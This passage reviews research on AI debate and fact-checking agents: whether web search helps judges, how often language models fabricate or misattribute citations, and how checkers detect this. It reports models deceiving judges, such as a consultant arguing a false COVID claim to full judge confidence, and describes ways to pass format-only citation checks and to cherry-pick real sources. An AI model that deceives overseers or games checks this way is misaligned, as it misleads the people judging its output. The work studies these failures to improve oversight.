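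In an analysis of persuasion strategies, two language models rated the transcripts and agreed that debaters relied on conflicting evidence, meaning facts that directly contradict the other side, for 67% of claims. The figure for consultants was between 43% and 56%, depending on the judge's views and on whether the consultant was right. These ratings suggest that debaters argued largely with facts, but they do not separate cited facts from uncited ones, because a fact recalled from training also counts as conflicting evidence.

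The judges could not open the sources and had to rely on what the debaters told them, and no program compared the citations with the pages. Debaters were asked to highlight key evidence and give a web address for it. In one version of the experiment, model judges played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, and their instructions counted evidence as verified if it had both highlighted words and an address. This rule checked only the format, so a debater could satisfy it by attaching an address to any phrase, whereas the quote tool's verified mark required the words to appear in the source.

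The debaters had a reason to stretch the evidence, because their instructions called winning "the primary objective, not absolute honesty". In a debate, the opponent had the same pool of sources and could object, but a consultant had no opponent to do so. In one consultancy that Rahman and colleagues reproduce, the consultant had to argue against the true claim that air conditioning had carried droplets containing the coronavirus. It cited a study of a restaurant in Guangzhou, conceded that air conditioning might have helped to spread droplets there, and then blamed the direction of the airflow instead of the air conditioning. The judge asked two rounds of questions about airborne virus and air conditioners but none about the study. The judge began 75% confident that the claim was true and ended 100% confident that it was false.

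### Agents that search in order to agree

Fact-checking systems show more clearly what search adds, because their designers have tested them with and without it. In many of these systems, "debate" means a discussion in which every agent tries to find the right answer. Tool-MAD, for example, instructs its agents to aim for a consensus on an accurate answer. No agent has to defend a falsehood, so the system's error rate measures honest mistakes rather than how often a deceptive debater wins.

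Tool-MAD has two agents, one that searches a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles and one that searches the live web. Each decides whether its evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The discussion ends early if both agents give the same answer and both answers score well enough on two measures. Otherwise, it ends after three rounds, and a judge model decides based on the claim, the full discussion and the scores.

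One of the measures is faithfulness. A language model breaks an answer into separate statements and decides whether each follows from the retrieved documents:

faithfulness = supported statements / all statements.

An answer with five statements, four of which the documents support, scores 0.8 for faithfulness. The other measure, answer relevance, tests whether the agent is still on topic. A model writes questions that the answer might be responding to, and software calculates how similar in meaning they are to the original question. Finishing early requires at least 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance.

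Jeong and colleagues found that correct answers had higher average scores than incorrect ones on all four of their test sets. This makes the scores useful among agents seeking the truth. But faithfulness measures agreement with whatever the agent retrieved, so an accurate report of a false page would score 1. A debater trying to win with the wrong answer could search until it found such a page. Because the judge is told that a higher score is a sign of greater reliability, this would help the debater.

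The most informative test changed only the agents' tools. It used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and 200 claims from each of the four test sets. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four sets.

| Tools | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither agent has a search tool | 51.8% |
| One has live search, the other no tool | 55.1% |
| One has the Wikipedia collection, the other no tool | 61.1% |
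| Both have live search | 62.9% |
| Both have the Wikipedia collection | 63.3% |
| One has each | 71.0% |

Giving the agents different sources added about eight points over giving them the same one. Jeong and colleagues say this is because two agents with the same tool tend to find the same pages and miss the same things. The strong results for the Wikipedia collection may be partly due to the choice of tests, because two of the four test sets consist of claims derived from Wikipedia.

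Searching with new queries after the opponent replied made much less difference. When the agents searched only for the original claim in every round, accuracy fell by 2.5 points on one test set, 2 on another and 1 on a third, and did not change on the fourth. Each set has 200 claims, so the largest drop amounts to five claims. The margin of error for each score is about six points either way, so these differences could be noise. New queries did find the missing fact in some examples, but such cases appear to be uncommon.

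The comparison with earlier systems is less clear. With GPT-4o mini, debate without retrieval averaged 52.9%. MADKE, a system that retrieves documents once before the debate, averaged 68.0%, and Tool-MAD averaged 71.0%, so most of the improvement came with the system that searched once. With Llama 3.3 70B, Tool-MAD reached 74.0% and MADKE 56.5%, below the 58.4% the model achieved alone. Tool-MAD differs from MADKE in its tools and scores as well as in how often it searches, so neither gap isolates the effect of repeated searching.

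### Whether a duty to search helps

A citation requirement in effect obliges debaters to search, even when they are sure of their facts. In *MAD-Fact*, Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested an obligation to search, using a system that checks long answers written by language models. One agent splits an answer into short factual claims, three others discuss each claim for up to two rounds, and a majority vote decides whether it is true. The agents play different roles, such as a critic or a news writer, but none has to defend a particular verdict. Whatever one agent finds goes into a pool that all three can read.

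The study compared three rules for when agents search. Under the optional rule, each agent decides in the opening round whether it is confident enough to speak without searching. The mandatory rule makes every agent search before it speaks. The adaptive rule begins with optional searching and ends the discussion if all three agents agree. Otherwise, they must search before the next round.

With GPT-4o as the agents, all three rules had an average F1 of 0.68 for identifying false claims over five test sets. F1, unlike F2, gives equal weight to precision and recall. SAFE, an earlier system that relies on a single verifier, averaged 0.69. Mandatory searching scored higher than optional searching on one test set (0.74 against 0.64) but lower on another (0.67 against 0.72). Requiring searches therefore brought no consistent benefit over letting the agents choose, though their role descriptions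 already encouraged them to use the search tool.

Ning and colleagues consider the adaptive rule the weakest of the three and attribute this to its early stopping. When all three agents made the same mistake in the opening round, the discussion ended before any of them had to look for evidence. A rule that requires sources only for disputed claims has the same weakness, because an undisputed false claim never triggers a search.

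Removing the search tool altogether did much more damage. In a test with GPT-4o mini on two sets of claims, the share of false claims that the system accepted rose from 24% to 48% on one set and from 25% to 52% on the other. Removing the second round of discussion instead raised the shares only to 29% and 34%. At least for these agents, finding false claims depended more on having evidence than on discussing it longer. The percentages are rough because the sets contained only 42 and 56 false claims. A newer model with more factual knowledge might also depend less on search.

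Accepted falsehoods doubled without web access, which is probably the best evidence here that such access can protect a judge from false claims. But no agent was trying to get those claims accepted, and an adversary with the same tool would search for pages to defend them.

### More discussion of the same evidence

If evidence matters more than discussion, agents that share the same evidence should gain little from debating. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) studied this case with three agents, all running on GPT-5.5 Chat. Each read the same claim and passage and decided whether the passage supported the claim. One was told to be sceptical, one to look for support and one to check technical details. They judged the claim separately, read one another's arguments, and judged it again. A fixed set of rules then combined their verdicts.

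A panel can help if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three agents is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

or about 90% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many agents join. The errors of Ji's agents were strongly correlated, particularly those of the agent looking for support and the one checking technical details.

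The panel scored between 4.4 points below and 8.5 points above a single model across six test sets. It was reliably better on two sets, reliably worse on one, and not clearly different on the other three. As Ji acknowledges, these differences do not measure the effect of debate, because the single model, GPT-5 mini, was not the model used in the panel. On the set with the largest gain, the panel did slightly worse than another single model.

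The analysis of the panel's own arguments does not depend on that comparison. Ji measured how far each second-round argument departed in meaning from everything said in the opening round, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The median was 0.068, so a typical argument mostly repeated what the panel had already heard. An agent's confidence in the second round correlated closely with its earlier confidence (0.69) but only weakly with whether it was right (0.10).

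Much of the change in accuracy came from a shift in how readily the panel accepted claims. On a set of answers that models wrote from retrieved documents, the panel caught 10.7 percentage points more of the unsupported claims than the single model did, but it accepted 6.7 points fewer of the supported ones. Such a shift improves accuracy if the single model accepted too many claims and reduces it if the single model already rejected too many.

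Better instructions did not remove the shared errors. Ji used a language model to rewrite the agents' prompts based on their mistakes, and one rewrite of the sceptic's prompt raised accuracy by about five points in two separate tests. But of 120 claims held back for testing, the panel got 49 wrong under every set of prompts.

Ji's task was to judge whether a given passage supported a claim, so an agent could not have helped by finding another source. The result therefore concerns what discussion can add when the evidence is fixed, and it fits with the advantage Tool-MAD gained from giving its agents different tools. Discussion may still be useful in this setting, since agents who could read the earlier arguments in full were 4.8 points more accurate on one set than agents who could not. An argument can also draw attention to a detail another agent overlooked, even if it adds no new information.

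### Opposing sides with shared evidence

*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DebateCV, a system in which one debater must support a claim and the other must refute it. A moderator summarises each round, stops the debate when neither side has anything new to add, and gives the verdict. Both debaters receive the same evidence before they begin, and neither searches for more.

The design responds to a weakness in fact-checkers that use a single model. One of the best such systems rejected the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas because of a 2008 figure of 36%. It had also retrieved a more recent source that gave 52%, but did not work out which figure was current. Two debaters who must each defend one of the figures have a reason to bring up the dates.

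He and colleagues tested the system on 500 real claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset that provides about 1,000 online sources for each claim. Accuracy was 3.0% higher than that of existing methods when the debaters received the evidence that human fact-checkers had used, and 1.8% higher when an automatic tool had picked the evidence. These gains are at most 15 and 9 claims. They also include the effect of training the moderator on simulated debates. Without that training, the moderator struggled with complex claims that needed a long debate. The benefit of two opposed debaters is therefore smaller than the reported gains, or at least less certain.

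The accuracy figures also can't be converted into a deceptive win rate, because AVeriTeC has two labels besides supported and refuted. One is for claims with too little evidence, and the other is for claims where the evidence conflicts or is cherry-picked. For these claims, both debaters are defending a wrong answer, and the moderator should side with neither. Open-domain questions are often like this, but most debate experiments use questions with two possible answers, exactly one of which is right.

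### The missing comparison

None of these five studies compares how often the wrong side wins with and without web access. Rahman and colleagues gave every debater sources. Tool-MAD and MAD-Fact switched searching on and off, but their agents had no wrong answer to defend. The study by He and colleagues varied the evidence given to opposed debaters and included a condition with none, but the debaters never searched, and the verdicts were scored under four labels.

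A direct test would assign debaters opposing answers and let both search in half of the debates, keeping the claims, models and judges the same. Adding debates in which only one side can search would also help. For example, if web access for the honest debater lowered the deceptive win rate by ten points and access for the dishonest debater raised it by eight, giving both access might appear to do little because the two effects could largely offset each other.

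Whether web search favours the honest debater probably depends on the subject. It should on COVID-19, where Rahman and colleagues found reliable sources far more easily than misinformation. On an obscure question, the only page either debater finds may be misleading, leaving the honest debater with nothing to cite against it.

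## Fabricated and misattributed citations, and the tools that catch them

Web access helps a judge only if debaters accurately report what they find. Researchers have measured how often language models invent references, alter quotations or cite pages that do not support their claims. Almost all of these studies tested models writing ordinary answers, not debating. The rates vary widely, partly because only some of the models could search and partly because researchers count different things as errors.

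### References written from memory

Models without a search tool recall references from training and often invent them. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published papers and asked 26 models to supply it. A program looked up each title in four bibliographic indexes. It classed a reference as verifiable if the title belonged to a real paper and an identifier led to that paper, as a partial match if only the title was real, and as fabricated if no index contained the title. Of 24,518 responses, 55% were fabricated, 31% were verifiable and 12% were partial matches. In the other 2%, the model declined to answer.

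That average includes some very small models and some from 2023. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10%, but it declined more than half the prompts, and 21% of the references it gave were fabricated. A debater under a citation requirement may not be free to decline, so 21% is the more relevant figure, and the rate could be higher if the model had to give a reference for every prompt. The passages may have been unusually hard, because 50 of the 69 had appeared in print with a fabricated reference.

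A citation with a real title can still contain other errors. Among verifiable references, the author list was right only 52% of the time. When the list was wrong, models usually gave the correct first author and invented the co-authors.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten models on four subjects, including structural engineering and climate science, and searched three databases for the 69,557 citations the models produced. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model with web search looked for 75 of the unmatched works and found eight, so some were real.

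Naser also asked the models the same questions without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. A citation requirement may therefore lead a debater that can't search to fabricate citations, which a checker then has to catch.

Invented references also reach print. GPTZero, an AI detection company, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the company's staff confirmed 100 invented citations in 53 of them. Three to five reviewers had read each of those 53 papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found at least one invented reference in each of nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that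 confirmed cases at one computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. These counts show that the problem is growing, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate for models, because nobody knows how many of the references in those papers a model wrote.

### Citations made with a search tool

Searching makes invented sources much rarer. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten systems from 2024 and 2025 cited in answers to 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not work, and 3% to 13% had apparently never existed.

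Two of the systems were deep-research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Together they invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Most of that gap comes from one agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which invented 13.3%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models. Rao and colleagues suggest the agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not inspect its design.

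A working identifier may still lead to the wrong source. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave three open-weight models access to biomedical databases and audited the 4,863 identifiers they cited. Only 0.7% were invented. A language model then compared each claim with the title and abstract of the cited paper, and judged that 15.9% of the real papers did not support the claim. With a second judge model, the figure was 10.6%. One model's claim that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective was roughly right, but the identifier it gave belonged to a study of eye disease.

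In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate across a much wider range of subjects. They put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten models with web search, downloaded the cited pages, and had GPT-4o mini score how faithfully each sentence reflected its source. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% scored 1 or 2 out of 5, which counted as a failure. Failure rates ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across the models. GPT-5 misreported 42.3% of what it cited, even though it nearly always chose a suitable type of source for the subject.

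Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the distinct web addresses, and forums were especially likely to block downloads. They consider their failure rates conservative because forum pages are often poor sources. That is a good reason to expect more unsuitable sources among the missing pages, but a weaker reason to expect that those pages were misreported more often.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested public search engines and research agents on 303 questions in August 2025. The share of citations that supported their statements ranged from 31% for GPT-5 with ordinary search to 79% for GPT-5 in deep-research mode.

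These misattribution rates are not directly comparable, mainly because of how they treat partial support. Jeong's 15.9% leaves out papers that support only part of a claim. Jeong gives two figures for such papers, 47% and 28%, and counting them as failures would raise the error rate to roughly 40% to 60%. A debate rule that forbids "unsupported" citations would be ambiguous in the same way unless it specified how much of a claim the source must support.

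### Citation precision and recall

Researchers score a whole answer on citation precision, the share of its citations that support the claims they are attached to, and citation recall, the share of its claims that their citations support. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang used human raters to score AI search engines on both.

Suppose Alice, in the debate about the sleeping pill, makes a five-sentence argument.

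| Sentence | Citation | Does it support the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| 620 patients took the pill and 280 took a placebo. | Trial report | Yes |
| 31 patients on the pill fell, and 14 on the placebo. | Trial report | Yes |
| The pill therefore makes falls more likely. | Trial report | No |
| Falls in hospital often break bones. | None | – |
| Doctors have safer alternatives. | None | – |

Two of the three citations support their sentences, and two of the five sentences have support:

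precision = 2/3 = 67%

recall = 2/5 = 40%.

If Alice deletes the citation from the third sentence, precision rises to 100% while recall stays at 40%. A rule that penalizes only bad citations therefore rewards her for citing less. The low recall shows that support is missing, but recall weights all sentences equally, and this debate is about the unsupported third sentence.

Some scoring schemes give partial credit. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) counts full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. If the report only partly supported Alice's second sentence, her precision would be 1.5/3, or 50%, and her recall would be 1.5/5, or 30%.

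The two measures can differ widely. For YouChat's deep-research mode, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that 72% of the citations were accurate, but 75% of the relevant statements had no support in any source the system listed. A judge who checked only a sample of the citations would think well of an answer whose statements were mostly unsupported.

### Checking that the source exists

Automated checking usually begins with the easiest test, which is to look for the source. Rao and colleagues' program does this for web pages.

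1. It requests the address. If the page loads, the address passes.
2. If the server reports that the page does not exist, the program searches the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.
3. If the archive has a copy, the program classes the page as real but dead. If not, it classes the address as probably invented.
4. It marks any other outcome, such as a timeout or a refusal, as unknown.

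The archive is incomplete, so the program can mistake a real page that nobody saved for an invented one. It also can't tell what is behind paywalls or on sites that block automated visitors. In one experiment, 10% to 20% of addresses were classified as unknown. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% worked or were merely blocked, so treating every failed request as a fabrication would wrongly accuse many honest debaters. Jeong made this mistake at first in the biomedical audit, counting papers as missing when databases had temporarily refused requests because there were too many. This inflated the fabrication rate more than tenfold.

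For an academic reference, a program can compare the title, authors, journal and year with a database record. Topaz and colleagues also checked that the identifier and the title led to the same paper, and found a real immunotherapy title attached to the identifier of an economics paper. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), exact or lightly normalised text matching was enough to check 94.1% of the bibliographic fields. A language model handled the rest, and its judgments matched a human annotator's on 80.4% of a sample of 521.

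Models can use these checks to correct themselves. When Rao and colleagues let three models test their own URLs and replace the ones that failed, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same tool but kept proposing URLs that had already failed. The experiment tested only whether links worked, so a replacement page may still not support the claim.

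### Checking the quotation

If a citation includes a quotation, the next step is to search the source for those words, as the quote tool does in debates about a single story. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, applied this check to 14 models answering 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. The checking program ignored differences in formatting and allowed an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation.

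For 11 of the models, at least 94% of the quotations matched. For the other three, all small models, between 66% and 79% matched. Capable models therefore rarely misquote a text they have been given.

The match rate is a poor measure of whether quotations prove the claims. Claude Opus 5 attached a matching quotation to 98% of its claims, but those quotations fully supported only 37% of the claims. Across all 14 models, the share of quoted claims with full support ranged from 34% to 79%. In most failures, the claim contained a detail missing from the quotation. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised a pregnant patient to take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week, but the quotation contained only the aspirin recommendation, not the week. Less often, a model turned a cautious recommendation into a firm one, applied advice for one group of patients to everyone, or presented a correlation as a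 cause.

When a language model searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, it found enough extra evidence to raise the share of supported claims from 37% to 85%. Claude Opus 5 had mostly quoted too little rather than made things up. Stricter instructions to quote support for every point helped most models. In a debate, however, a judge who sees only the quotation cannot tell an honest debater who quoted too little from a dishonest one who added a false detail.

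Pages on the open web change, so saving a copy of each page at retrieval would let the program search the version the debater saw.

### Checking support

A support check decides whether a passage backs a claim. Older systems often used an entailment model, a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Most recent audits instead ask a general language model to choose a label such as full, partial or no support. The checker often splits a long answer into separate claims first, as Tool-MAD does.

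Researchers test how reliable these checkers are by comparing their labels with people's. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had 15 researchers assess 80 claims from research reports, while *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several models with a human annotator on 102 claims. The table also includes results from the studies introduced above. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

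| Study | Sample | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | 6,742 labels on a three-level scale | 56% |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | 80 claims | 75% on whether a citation supports its claim |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | 102 claims | 80% to 90%, depending on the model |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 100 checks | Correlation of 0.62 |
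| Seo and colleagues | 200 items for each type of label | Kappa of 0.79 to 0.88 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 70 claims | Kappa of 0.81 and 0.86 for two annotators |
| Jeong | Small check by non-experts | Kappa of 0.29 and 0.51 |

Annotators mostly agreed when Zhang and colleagues asked whether a short quotation covers a single sentence. Those annotators were two of the study's authors, who presumably shared an understanding of the labels. Annotators agreed less in the biomedical audit, where non-experts had to relate technical claims to research papers.

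Human judgment is an imperfect standard too. To study disagreements between GPT-4o and the human judges, Thakur and colleagues asked an independent person to reassess 537 items. This person's labels agreed poorly with both, but somewhat better with GPT-4o's (a kappa of 0.27) than with the original judges' (0.07).

Checkers can be too lenient or too strict. In Thakur and colleagues' study, human judges found no support for 35% of the items, while GPT-4o found none for 18%, largely because it gave more partial credit. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, 85% of the disagreements were cases where the model accepted a claim as fully supported and the researchers did not. In the audit of multimodal search, GPT-5.2 was too strict, flagging 12 claims that the annotator accepted, apparently because it treated slight overstatement as an error.

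Ji's tests show that a checker can be too strict with complex claims. On five sets of claims with known labels, a single GPT-5 mini judge was right 64% to 83% of the time. In a sixth set, each item combined four claims and counted as supported only if all four were. The judge was right on 48.5% of these items, slightly worse than guessing, because it rejected nearly every item that the evidence fully supported. The panel of three GPT-5.5 agents accepted only 3.8% of those fully supported items. A debater who puts several accurate claims into one sentence could therefore fail a check that each claim would pass on its own.

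Checkers also need access to the cited source. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded about 15% of the pages in their audit because paywalls or dead links prevented extraction. A debate still has to rule on such citations. Accepting them would let a dishonest debater avoid scrutiny by citing paywalled sources, while rejecting them would penalise honest use of academic journals. Where only the abstract is free, checking that alone may be a reasonable compromise. When Jeong repeated 149 of the biomedical checks with the full text, 16.1% of the citations were unsupported, almost the same share as with abstracts.

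### Citations that can only point to retrieved text

A system can make invented sources impossible instead of detecting them. The software numbers the passages that a search returns, and the model cites a number instead of writing out a title or address. The software rejects any number that is not on the list. Some deep-research agents keep a list of this kind, such as the registry of verified web addresses described in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026).

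The same method can prevent misquotation. A model trained with LongCite, a 2025 system that Zhang and colleagues describe, cites sentences in its source text by their position. The software can then copy each cited sentence from the source, so the model cannot alter it. Retrieval can also supply the full list of authors, which Topaz and colleagues recommend because models often invent co-authors.

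A model can still cite the wrong passage. In the TREC evaluation that Thakur and colleagues report, 45 systems answered questions and cited passages from a fixed collection of about 113 million. Human judges found full support for 41% of the items they labelled, partial support for 25% and none for 35%. The last figure includes sentences with no citation, so it overstates how often the systems chose a wrong passage. But the partial cases show that a citation to a real passage often provides incomplete evidence.

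If debaters can cite only retrieved text, their sources must exist, and if the software copies the quoted words, the quotations must be accurate. Someone or something still has to check whether each source supports the claim, which is less reliable than checking that a source exists or that a quotation is accurate.

### Why half the alarms can be false

Even a good support checker raises many false alarms when most citations are sound. Suppose 10% of citations are unsupported, and the checker is right 90% of the time on both supported and unsupported ones. Out of 1,000 citations:

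- 100 are unsupported, and the checker flags 90 of them
- 900 are supported, and the checker wrongly flags 90 of them.

Half of the 180 alarms are false. In general, if *b* is the share of unsupported citations and *a* is the checker's accuracy on both kinds, the share of alarms that are correct is

*ba* / [*ba* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)].

At a rate of 30%, close to what Seo and colleagues found, 79% of the same checker's alarms would be correct. If an existence check were also 90% accurate, and 0.7% of identifiers were invented, as in Jeong's audit, only 6% of its alarms would be correct. Existence checks therefore need to be far more accurate than support checks to be useful, which is why mistaking a blocked page for an invented one is so damaging.

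A citation that passes the check is much less likely to be unsupported than one that is flagged. In the example with 1,000 citations, 820 pass, and only 10 of those (1.2%) are unsupported. The checker therefore gives a judge stronger evidence that a citation is sound than that misconduct occurred. If every alarm led to an automatic penalty, half the penalties would fall on sound citations.

A second check on the flagged citations could help. If its errors were independent of the first check's, it would confirm 81 of the 90 correct alarms and only 9 of the 90 false ones, so 90% of the confirmed alarms would be right. Two copies of the same model are unlikely to make independent errors, though, since Ji found that agents running on one model made strongly correlated mistakes. A person or a different model would be a better second checker.

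### Debaters assigned a false answer

None of these audits covered debaters assigned to defend a false answer, and there may be no published error rate for such debaters' citations. The COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues comes close, because half of its debaters had to argue for the wrong verdict. Its judging criteria included proper citation, but no program checked the citations.

Such debaters would probably have a higher error rate than the models in the audits, which were trying to answer a question. Zhang and colleagues also chose questions whose answers were in their guidelines. A debater assigned a false answer may find no source it can honestly cite for its central claim, and must then misrepresent a real source, invent one or leave the claim without a citation.

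Selecting the most persuasive of 16 drafts, as Khan and colleagues did, could make this worse. If each draft independently had a 10% chance of containing an unsupported citation, the chance that at least one of the 16 did would be

1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81%.

If nobody checks the citations and the draft with an unsupported citation is the most convincing, the selection process will pick it. Over many debates, training a debater to win could similarly favor unsupported citations.

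On the other hand, a debater defending the false answer can cite a real page accurately if it finds one that supports its case, so it might misattribute sources no more often than an honest debater. It may also avoid bad citations because its opponent can expose them. Finding out which effect is larger would require measuring misattribution directly, with the same models defending right and wrong answers to the same questions.

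The difference affects how much a judge can learn from a flagged citation. Suppose 5% of an honest debater's citations are unsupported and 30% of a dishonest one's are. A perfect checker would flag the dishonest debater's citations six times as often. The 90% accurate checker would flag 14% of the honest debater's citations and 34% of the dishonest one's, so a single flag would multiply the odds that a debater is dishonest by only about 2.4. If both debaters had the same rate of unsupported citations, flags would not help the judge identify which of them was defending the false answer.

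## Real sources used to support a false answer

A debater can defend a false answer with citations that pass every automated check. The sources exist, the quotations match, and the passages support the claims. The debater misleads the judge by citing sources and passages selectively.

A quotation taken out of context, as in the example of the captain and the ship, can also pass a support check that covers only the quoted words. Checking the whole sentence it came from would probably reveal the problem, so this is one of the easier tricks to catch.

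Outdated sources are harder to spot, because the evidence that a page is out of date is usually on a later page. In the debate over the sleeping pill, Alice could cite old guidance about a dose that doctors no longer prescribe, and every word would be accurate. Retracted work is easier to catch, but a list of retractions covers only the retracted articles. If Alice cites a review that included a retracted trial in its evidence, the review will not be on the list, because it has not been retracted.

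A source can also come from a weak publisher, such as a journal that prints almost anything for a fee. Several pages may repeat the same original source, so that ten citations provide no more evidence than one. Cherry-picking can mislead even when every source is recent, reputable and independent of the others.

### Four studies out of twenty

Suppose 20 independent studies have tested whether the pill makes falls more likely, and each had an 80% chance of reaching the right answer. The pill does not increase falls. Sixteen studies found this, and four found that it does increase them.

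A study is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as likely to support an answer if that answer is true. A judge who sees *m* studies for the true answer and *n* for the false one should therefore multiply the odds in favour of the truth by

4^(*m* − *n*).

The table assumes that the judge starts at even odds and takes the studies at face value.

| What the judge sees | Studies for the true answer | Studies for the false answer | Resulting odds |
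|---|---|---|---|
| Only Alice's citations | 0 | 4 | 256 to 1 for the false answer |
| Up to four citations from each side | 4 | 4 | Even |
| Up to eight citations from each side | 8 | 4 | 256 to 1 for the truth |
| All 20 studies | 16 | 4 | 4¹², or about 16.8 million to 1, for the truth |

A judge who sees only Alice's four studies should be more than 99% confident in the false answer. If each side may cite four, the evidence cancels out and leaves the judge at the starting odds, although the full record favours Bob by 16 studies to 4. With a limit of eight, Bob can cite eight studies against Alice's four, so a tight limit on citations helps whichever side has less evidence.

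The figure of 256 to 1 is correct only if nobody selected the four studies for their results. Suppose the judge knows that Alice went through all 20. She would almost certainly find at least four studies reporting an increase in falls if the pill does cause one, but she would still have a 59% chance of finding them if it doesn't. Her citations should then multiply the odds in her favour by only 1 / 0.59, or about 1.7. The judge has to know that 20 studies exist to make this correction, and Alice has no reason to mention it.

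The calculation also assumes that the studies are independent. If Alice's four sources are news stories about one trial, they should move the odds by a factor of 4, not 256.

*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) found that selected true statements could lead language models to false conclusions, with success rates of up to 74.4% against proprietary models and 70.6% against open-weight ones.

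### Showing the judge the whole record

A systematic review collects every study that meets criteria fixed in advance and combines the results. Bob can cite one that covers all 20 studies, so the judge gets the full count despite the limit of four citations. But a review can include only the studies the reviewers can find. If journals published all four studies that found an increase and only four of the 16 that did not, the review would count four on each side. Many questions have no review, or have two that used different criteria and disagree.

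Another fix is to show the judge and the opponent how each debater searched. The search software can log every query, its results and the pages the debater opened. The judge would then see that Alice cited four of 20 studies. The software has to keep the log because Alice could leave searches out of one she wrote herself. She could still use a biased query that returns only the four studies she wants, but Bob can see the query and run a neutral one.

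If the judge has no time to read 20 studies, a program could draw four at random from the log. In this example, most of the four would support the truth in 84% of draws, they would split evenly in 15%, and most would support the false answer in 1.3%.

Detecting cherry-picking from the citations alone is much harder. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes one attempt, a program that compares the pieces of evidence for a claim in pairs. It flags the claim if two pieces assert the same relationship, such as one thing causing another, but about dissimilar or opposite things. This can expose inconsistent evidence, but Alice's four studies agree with one another, so the program would find no mismatch.

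### What the opponent can add

In a debate, the opponent can counter cherry-picking by presenting the evidence the other side left out. Bob has 16 studies to choose from. To correct the judge, he must find some of them, have room to present them and persuade the judge that they outweigh Alice's. If he managed each step 80% of the time, independently of the others, he would succeed in about half of all debates (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

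Finding the evidence is difficult even in a short text. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater's poor use of quotations contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts they examined, even though the debater had access to the whole story.

The space each debater gets matters because exposing an omission takes more words than making one. Alice can write that four trials found an increase in falls. If Bob replies with four trials that didn't, the evidence looks evenly split. He would do better to argue that 16 of the 20 trials found no increase, but he would need to cite a review or a search log, because no single trial can support a claim about the whole literature.

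A judge who sees the evidence on both sides may still ignore one side. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave language models claims with evidence for and against each, and let the models answer with any of AVeriTeC's four labels. On 150 claims labeled "conflicting", a panel of three models still picked a side 18.7% of the time. Four other models, judging individually, did so 21.3% to 48.0% of the time. Their instructions told them not to reduce a conflict to one side and included three examples of the correct label.

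One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered that the evidence refuted the claim, with an average confidence of 0.96.

Xu then asked the individual models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. Two of them gave usable results, and both answered yes in about two thirds of the cases where they had picked a side. They could identify the opposing evidence when asked, but it had not changed their verdicts.

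These results apply only partly to debate. Most debate judges have to pick a side, so picking one is not an error in itself. The models also picked a side about as often when the evidence was insufficient, which suggests a general tendency to give definite verdicts. Nobody has independently confirmed that the 150 claims' label is correct.

### Accurate reports that reveal something else

Holland and colleagues illustrate their concern about accurate but selective reports with a debater who must show that a bridge is unsafe, when it is in fact unsafe. The debater picks evidence that also suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but also receives information about the cause of the damage, which nobody had asked about.

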